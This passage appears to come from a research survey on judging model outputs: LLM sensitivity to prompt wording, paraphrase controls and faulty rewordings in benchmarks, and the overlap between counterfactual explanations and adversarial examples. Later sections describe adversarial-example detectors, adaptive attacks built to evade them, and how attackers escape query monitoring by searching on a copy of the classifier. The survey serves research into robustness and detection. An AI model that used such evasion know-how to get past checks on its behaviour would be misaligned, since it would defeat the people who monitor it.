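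Changing the question's form can have a much larger effect. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) examined whether judges could rely on language models for the ordinary meaning of legal terms. They gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. Some forms swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and others asked whether the person was *not* covered or whether the model disagreed with a statement. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same judgement in all nine forms.

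The negative forms test more than paraphrase, because the same judgement then requires the opposite word. A model that always picks "yes", or the first option in a list, ends up with "covered" in five forms and "not covered" in four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split its judgements five to four in 129 of the 138 disputes, as it would if it always picked the same answer or position. GPT-4 was much more consistent, giving the same judgement in at least eight forms for 68 disputes. Double negatives are hard for people too, but removing the four most troublesome forms still left full agreement in only 33% of cases. Apart from GPT-4, the models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Its warning about "prompt shopping", where a lawyer tries different phrasings until one gives the desired result, applies wherever answers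 vary this much.

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, got a more favourable result with newer models. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short situations, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an old chat. The length of the lists often changed, but their content stayed similar. Similarity scores averaged 0.80 to 0.86, while answers to unrelated situations scored 0.57 to 0.69.

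Kilov and colleagues concede that a model that always gave the same stock answer would look perfectly stable. Their comparison with unrelated situations would detect such a model, because its answers to those would be just as similar, but it would not detect a model that ignores one decisive word. Changing "she returned the money" to "she never returned the money" should alter the list of moral features, but the benchmark has no edits of this kind.

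### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Paraphrases also serve as a control for edits that alter a fact. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. When a fairness test edits a description of a person, changed answers can therefore reflect general sensitivity to wording rather than prejudice.

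The paraphrase has to alter about as much text as the edit it is compared with, because heavier paraphrasing can reverse more answers. For one kind of medical question, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text reversed 6% of answers, and those that altered 60% reversed 14%. Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to retest an earlier claim that gender and writing style affect medical advice, and only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant. The method still detected an effect in short biographies, where changing a man to a woman caused a small but clear shift in a model's predictions away from "professor" and towards "nurse".

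### Who decides that the meaning is the same?

All these results depend on a judgement about whether each edit changed the meaning. People are the natural judges, but they make mistakes and disagree. Kaushik and colleagues rejected about 2% of the revised film reviews as plainly wrong. For a second task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they had three more workers check every pair and discarded about 9% of the data. People are also slow. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) needed five paraphrases for each of more than 50,000 questions and used a language model because writing them by hand was not feasible.

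An entailment model, a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could check whether the original and edited texts imply each other. But such classifiers have handled small edits badly. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, one classifier's accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points when workers had revised the first sentence of each pair. Another got 69% of the original pairs right without seeing the first sentence.

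Language models now do much of the checking that rewordings keep their meaning. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), two models compared 285 reworded questions with the originals and accepted 262. The researchers read 50 rewordings themselves and found no change of meaning. That is reassuring, but a random sample of 50 with no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

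Thomas and Thomas flagged a rewording as possibly faulty when most models accepted the original theorem but rejected the reworded version. In 7 of 15 rewordings of one type, the language model that wrote them had turned a one-way implication into "if and only if", which made a true statement false. The test had therefore marked models wrong for correctly answering "false". The check caught all seven errors, but it misses errors that leave the expected answer unchanged. It could also discard a sound rewording that most models get wrong, which would make them look more robust than they are.

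Even a few faulty paraphrases can distort a benchmark's results. Thomas and Thomas found 4 among 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published benchmark. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, because it had given the expected answers to the faulty questions. The effect is larger when a model must answer every version of an item correctly. If 5% of rewordings are faulty and each item has six, about 26% of items contain at least one, and a perfect model would appear to fail those items.

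The 7.72-point drop on MMLU may partly reflect changes in the questions' meaning. Kostić and colleagues told their rewriting model to keep technical terms, but in their example it changed the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities". They don't report having people check the rewrites. If 15% of the four-option questions became unanswerable in this way and models had to guess, a model that had scored 80% would lose about 8 points and one that had scored 39% would lose about 2. The actual losses at those levels were 8.3 to 9.4 points and 2.7 points. Sensitivity to wording could also cause larger losses in higher-scoring models, because they have more correct answers to lose. Someone would have to read a sample of the rewritten questions to tell which explanation is right.

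In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the same mistake has the opposite effect. A paraphrase that accidentally alters a patient's symptoms should change some answers, which raises the baseline and can hide a real effect of gender.

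## Judging a change of decision when the true class is unknown

A change of decision is easy to judge once someone has labelled the changed input, but often an observer knows only the two inputs, the two decisions and perhaps the classifier. Knowing how the changed input was found is not enough to tell whether the change is adversarial or legitimate, because the same kind of search produces both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations.

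### The same search finds explanations and attacks

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in an input for the decision to differ, for example "You would have received the loan if your income had been $2,000 higher". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 for people affected by automated decisions, who can use them to understand a decision, contest it or learn what to change. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the search for them as

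minimise over x′: d(x, x′) + λ · d′(h(x′), y′).

Here *d* is the distance between the original input *x* and the changed input x′, y′ is the decision the searcher wants, d′ measures how far the classifier's output is from it, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. An attacker looking for an adversarial example solves the same problem, and the true class does not appear in the formula.

Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples differ from counterfactuals mainly in their relation to the true class. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A classifier that never errs therefore has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, such as an image of a 9 that looks much like the original image of a 3.

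Counterfactuals and adversarial examples also differ, less importantly, in how close they must be to the original input. A counterfactual must be the closest input that receives a different decision, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Suppose the smallest change that would alter an applicant's decision is a higher income, and a slightly larger change also switches her gender, which has no effect on the score. If she saw only the larger change, she would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her.

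An observer can measure the distance but not the true class, which is the more important of the two properties. Freiesleben concedes that true labels are often expensive or unknown. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by using the model's confidence, rather than the true class, to separate adversarial examples from explanations. They run the search while training a model, use the unfinished results as adversarial examples, and treat a result as an explanation once the model is confident enough of the new class. They report that this makes the model more robust and its counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible. The training method needs no extra labels, but the model's confidence cannot show whether an observed change of decision was correct.

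### A loan refused by 0.4 points

Suppose a bank's linear classifier scores applicants on thirty variables and approves everyone with a score of at least 0. The bank measures each variable in standard deviations, and one standard deviation of income is $10,000. Income has a weight of 2. The other 29 variables have weights of +1 or −1 and record trivial things, such as the average time of day at which the applicant uses her card. One applicant scores −0.4, so the search has to find the smallest change that adds 0.4. The answer depends on the distance measure:

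| Distance to minimise | Change in income | Change in each of the other 29 variables |
|---|---|---|
| L1, the sum of the sizes of all changes | +$2,000 | None |
| L2 | +$242 | 0.012 standard deviations |
| L-infinity | +$129 | 0.013 standard deviations |

L1 puts the whole change into income because income adds the most points per unit. L2 penalises one large change more than many small ones, so it spreads the change over all thirty variables. If the time of card use has a standard deviation of two hours, the applicant would have to use her card about a minute and a half earlier or later and change 28 other habits just as slightly. The bank could print the L1 answer in a letter, but the L2 answer looks like an adversarial perturbation, even though the same algorithm and classifier produced both.

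Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove that this resemblance is exact under certain conditions. If the score is linear near the input, the L2 answer is

δ = (m / ‖w‖²) · w,

where *m* is the number of missing points and *w* the list of weights. In the example, *m* is 0.4 and ‖w‖² is 4 + 29 = 33. With suitable settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues and two standard attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, all return this shift. Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared an explanation method with an attack that both use generative models to keep the changed input realistic. Those two solve the same problem if they share a generative model and every feature may change.

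They then measured the resemblance on data about defendants and people's incomes, ranking the features by how much each method changed them. The average rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was between 0.90 and 1.00 for explanation methods and attacks of the same type. It fell as low as 0.63 when only one of the two methods used a generative model. To make the comparison fair, they used L2 distance and let every feature change, whereas tools for real applicants often favour changes to few features and exclude race, gender and age. The similarity therefore shows that the basic search does not separate explanations from attacks, but it may overstate how much such tools' output resembles an attack.

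### Features that mean something to people

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, distinguish adversarial perturbations from legitimate changes by whether the changed features mean something to people. Lists of pixel values and lists of incomes and debts are mathematically alike, but an applicant can understand a change in income, whereas a change in the redness of one pixel explains nothing.

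Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial changes fail to explain a classifier's decision because the distance measures used in attacks favor slight changes to many variables. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel often fools a network too, and that this doesn't explain the decision either. They also reject the claim that adversarial images could not be real images, because some still fool a network after being printed and photographed.

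Ideally, explanations of an image classifier's decisions would refer to the network's internal features. One such explanation might be that the network would have answered "car" instead of "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. But many units have no clear meaning. For example, researchers found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

A change that people understand can still be irrelevant. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. People understand what she changed, but the new decision is unjustified. Browne and Swift note that a counterfactual naming race or gender explains a decision and also gives people a reason to reject it. Their criterion therefore identifies changes that people can discuss, but does not determine which of them should affect the decision.

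On images, the plain search mostly finds adversarial examples. Freiesleben explains that training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different decision is therefore probably one the network never learned to classify. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, instead search among realistic images that a generative model can produce. With a set of image descriptions, they can also name the features that changed. This helps someone creating an explanation, but an observer who already has a changed image cannot choose how it was made.

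### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

If software could recognise adversarial perturbations, an observer would not need to know the true class. Many researchers considered detecting perturbations easier than building a robust classifier. Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closely linked.

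A detector in this sense is a classifier that may also reject an input, which is a form of abstention. It is robust at an input *x* with radius ε if it classifies *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within ε of *x*. Tramèr turns such a detector into an ordinary classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the possibly altered input. If it gives a class, return that class.
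2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for any input that it accepts, and return the class of that one.

Suppose the original input is 0.50, ε is 0.10 and an attacker submits 0.54, which the detector rejects. The classifier searches from 0.49 to 0.59 for an input that the detector accepts. It will find one, because the detector accepts 0.50. Any other accepted input in the range is within 0.10 of 0.50, so the detector classifies it correctly too. In general, the attacker moves the input by at most ε/2 and the search moves it by at most another ε/2, so the result stays within ε of the original. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

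For a deep network, the search in the second step is usually infeasible, so the construction does not produce a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector withstands 75% of attacks at some radius, an inefficient classifier exists that withstands 75% at half the radius, and researchers know roughly what the best classifiers achieve. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time, though none of their papers claimed such a breakthrough. These are four of the comparisons:

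| Images | Norm and radius | Accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best known classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The third detector is one of the two with plausible results. The first detector's result cannot be right, because 8.9 is more than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of another class. An attacker could replace most digits with a genuine picture of a different digit, which the detector could not recognise as an attack.

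The other claims could in theory be true, since unlimited computing time might make much better classifiers possible. Tramèr doubts this because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Provable results also fit the theorem well. One detector has a proven accuracy of 37% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the best proven classifier had 39% at 4/255. A likelier reason for the high claims is that most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks not designed to evade them.

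In Tramèr's definition, as in the fixed-radius view, an input is classified correctly if it gets its original label. So even a perfect detector of this kind would not distinguish adversarial changes from justified ones.

### How recent detectors perform

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a long cycle of broken defences. In 2017, researchers evaded all ten detection methods they examined, and a later study broke all thirteen defences it tested. The detectors proposed since 2025 have been tested against attackers who know how they work, and they perform much worse against those attackers than against ones who don't.

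Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, look for sudden jumps in a network's internal activity between consecutive layers. On CIFAR-10, their detector ranked images altered by AutoAttack as more suspicious than unaltered ones 99.99% of the time. When the attack also tried to lower the detector's score, the network and detector together, at a 5% false alarm rate, withstood it on only 21% to 23% of the images the network had originally classified correctly. Combining the detector with a network trained on adversarial examples raised this to over 93%. By Tramèr's reasoning, the 93% result is also a strong claim about classifiers at half the radius, so it needs tests with stronger attacks, which Yun and colleagues leave to future work.

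One of their experiments compares the original and changed images directly, which someone observing a changed decision could also do. An unusually large jump occurred in 87.5% of attacks but only 3.6% of random crops, flips and noise. However, none of these harmless changes was meant to alter the class. The experiment did not test changes such as a brushstroke that creates a new digit, which might cause the same kind of jump.

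In Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), *Learning to Verify*, a second network starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the original label from attacks designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an input if the second network gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector missed when every attack targeted that detector. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

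| Images | Four standard detectors, L-infinity attack | New detector, L-infinity attack | New detector, L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98–100% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 97–99% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 99.7–100% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The new detector is a clear improvement against L-infinity attacks, the type used in its training. In matching tests on CIFAR-10, that training reduced the share of these attacks it missed from 99.8% to 53.8%. But it misses nearly all L2 attacks on two of the three datasets.

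These error rates limit what we can infer about a single image from an alarm. On CIFAR-10, the detector catches about 43% of successful L-infinity attacks and wrongly flags 5.5% of unaltered images. If one image in 1,000 is such an attack, only about one alarm in 130 is correct. If there is no alarm, the odds of an attack fall by only about 40%.

The same two researchers also tried to move detectors from one classifier to another in *GraphRectify* (2026). Their detector ranked attacked images above unaltered ones 87.7% of the time on average, and 70.8% of its verdicts were correct at a fixed threshold. A detector moved without adaptation ranked attacked images higher only 29.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every attack weighted fooling the classifier and evading the detector equally, so an attacker who tried other weightings might do better.

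*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead looks for suspicious series of queries. An attacker without access to a network's internals usually has to submit many similar inputs to find one that works. In the paper's tests, an attack designed to evade such monitoring succeeded only by adding a lot of noise. A series of near-identical loan applications would be good evidence that someone was probing the bank's classifier. But this method can't be used to judge an isolated change, and an attacker with a copy of the classifier can search on that copy, where the queries aren't monitored.

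### Five checks on a single change

Without a reliable detector, an observer can combine several weaker sources of evidence:

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes of the same size | Whether the decision is unstable in many directions or only in a few | Whether the observed direction is relevant to the true class |
| Other, independently trained models | Whether the change exploits a peculiarity of one model | Whether a pattern that all the models use should count |
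| Direction towards real examples of the new class | Whether the input has become more like that class | Whether it now belongs to that class |
| A named feature that changed | What the classifier may have responded to | Whether the feature is relevant and the record true |
| A person's or a rule's verdict | The true class, if that person or rule sets the standard | The true class where the standard is an unknown fact |

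To run the first check, the observer adds many random changes of the same size to the original input and counts how often the decision flips. If none of 1,000 changes flips it, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. Experiments on images have found that random noise rarely flips a decision the way a computed perturbation does. In the loan example, no random change the size of the L2 shift would reverse the refusal, barring an exact match, because that shift is the smallest that can. About 3% of random changes as large as the $2,000 rise in income would reverse it. Both changes therefore have an unusual direction, and the check cannot show which one is meaningful.

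A second model can distinguish the two changes. Suppose the bank trains another classifier on different applicants. The new classifier gives this applicant the same score and assigns income the same weight, but the signs of the 29 trivial weights are random because they reflected chance patterns in the first dataset. The $2,000 rise in income again adds 0.4 points and changes the decision. The L2 shift adds only about 0.05 points on average, so the refusal stands.

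This works only if the models are independent. The second network in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's system began as a copy of the first, so agreement between them would be weak evidence. Models trained on the same biased loan decisions may also share a fault. And if card habits do help predict repayment, both classifiers may respond to the L2 shift, and the bank would then have to decide whether such habits should count.

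Altmeyer and colleagues supply a useful standard for the direction check, which is that a plausible change should give an unsuccessful applicant a profile like those of people who repaid their loans. Suppose that people who repaid earn $15,000 more on average than people who did not, and that the groups do not differ in the other 29 variables. The $2,000 rise points exactly from the second group's average toward the first's, with a cosine similarity of 1, while the L2 shift has a similarity of 0.35. But the rise covers only 13% of the distance between the averages, so the direction alone does not make the applicant a good risk. Projected Displacement applies a similar idea to images, but distances between pixel values are a poor guide to what a picture shows.

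Naming the changed feature lets people debate its relevance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual ideally change only one concept, because if both the smile and the lighting in a picture differ, the cause of the new decision is unclear. Freiesleben suggests using causal knowledge to test relevance. If a small change affects only features with no causal influence on the true class, a new decision is unjustified. A complete causal model is rarely available, but partial knowledge may be enough. A bank that knows pets don't affect repayment can reject the decision based on two extra pets without knowing everything that does affect repayment.

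However, knowing which feature changed is not enough to determine whether the record is true. A higher income on the form may reflect a new job or a lie. Even an honest change may not have the predicted effect, because other features change with it. In another of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant works for years to reach the income given in the explanation, and the bank then refuses her because she is older.

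Only the fifth check can establish the true class directly, as a voting rule does once someone confirms the date of birth. For a photograph, people should see the changed version without the original or the classifier's answer, since either could influence them. If they still see a panda while several independent models switch to "wombat", the models probably all use a pattern that people ignore. If people disagree about what the image shows, it may have no single true class, and then no one can call it adversarial under Freiesleben's definition.

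Loan decisions are harder to judge because an expert's opinion about an applicant is only another prediction. Browne and Swift go further and argue that a loan decision has no independent truth to match, since the decision itself determines what happens. Repayment does provide a standard for borrowers, but the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. By approving some borderline applicants at random, it could learn how often people with similar files repay and whether an extra $2,000 of income makes a difference, but not whether this applicant would have repaid at her old income.
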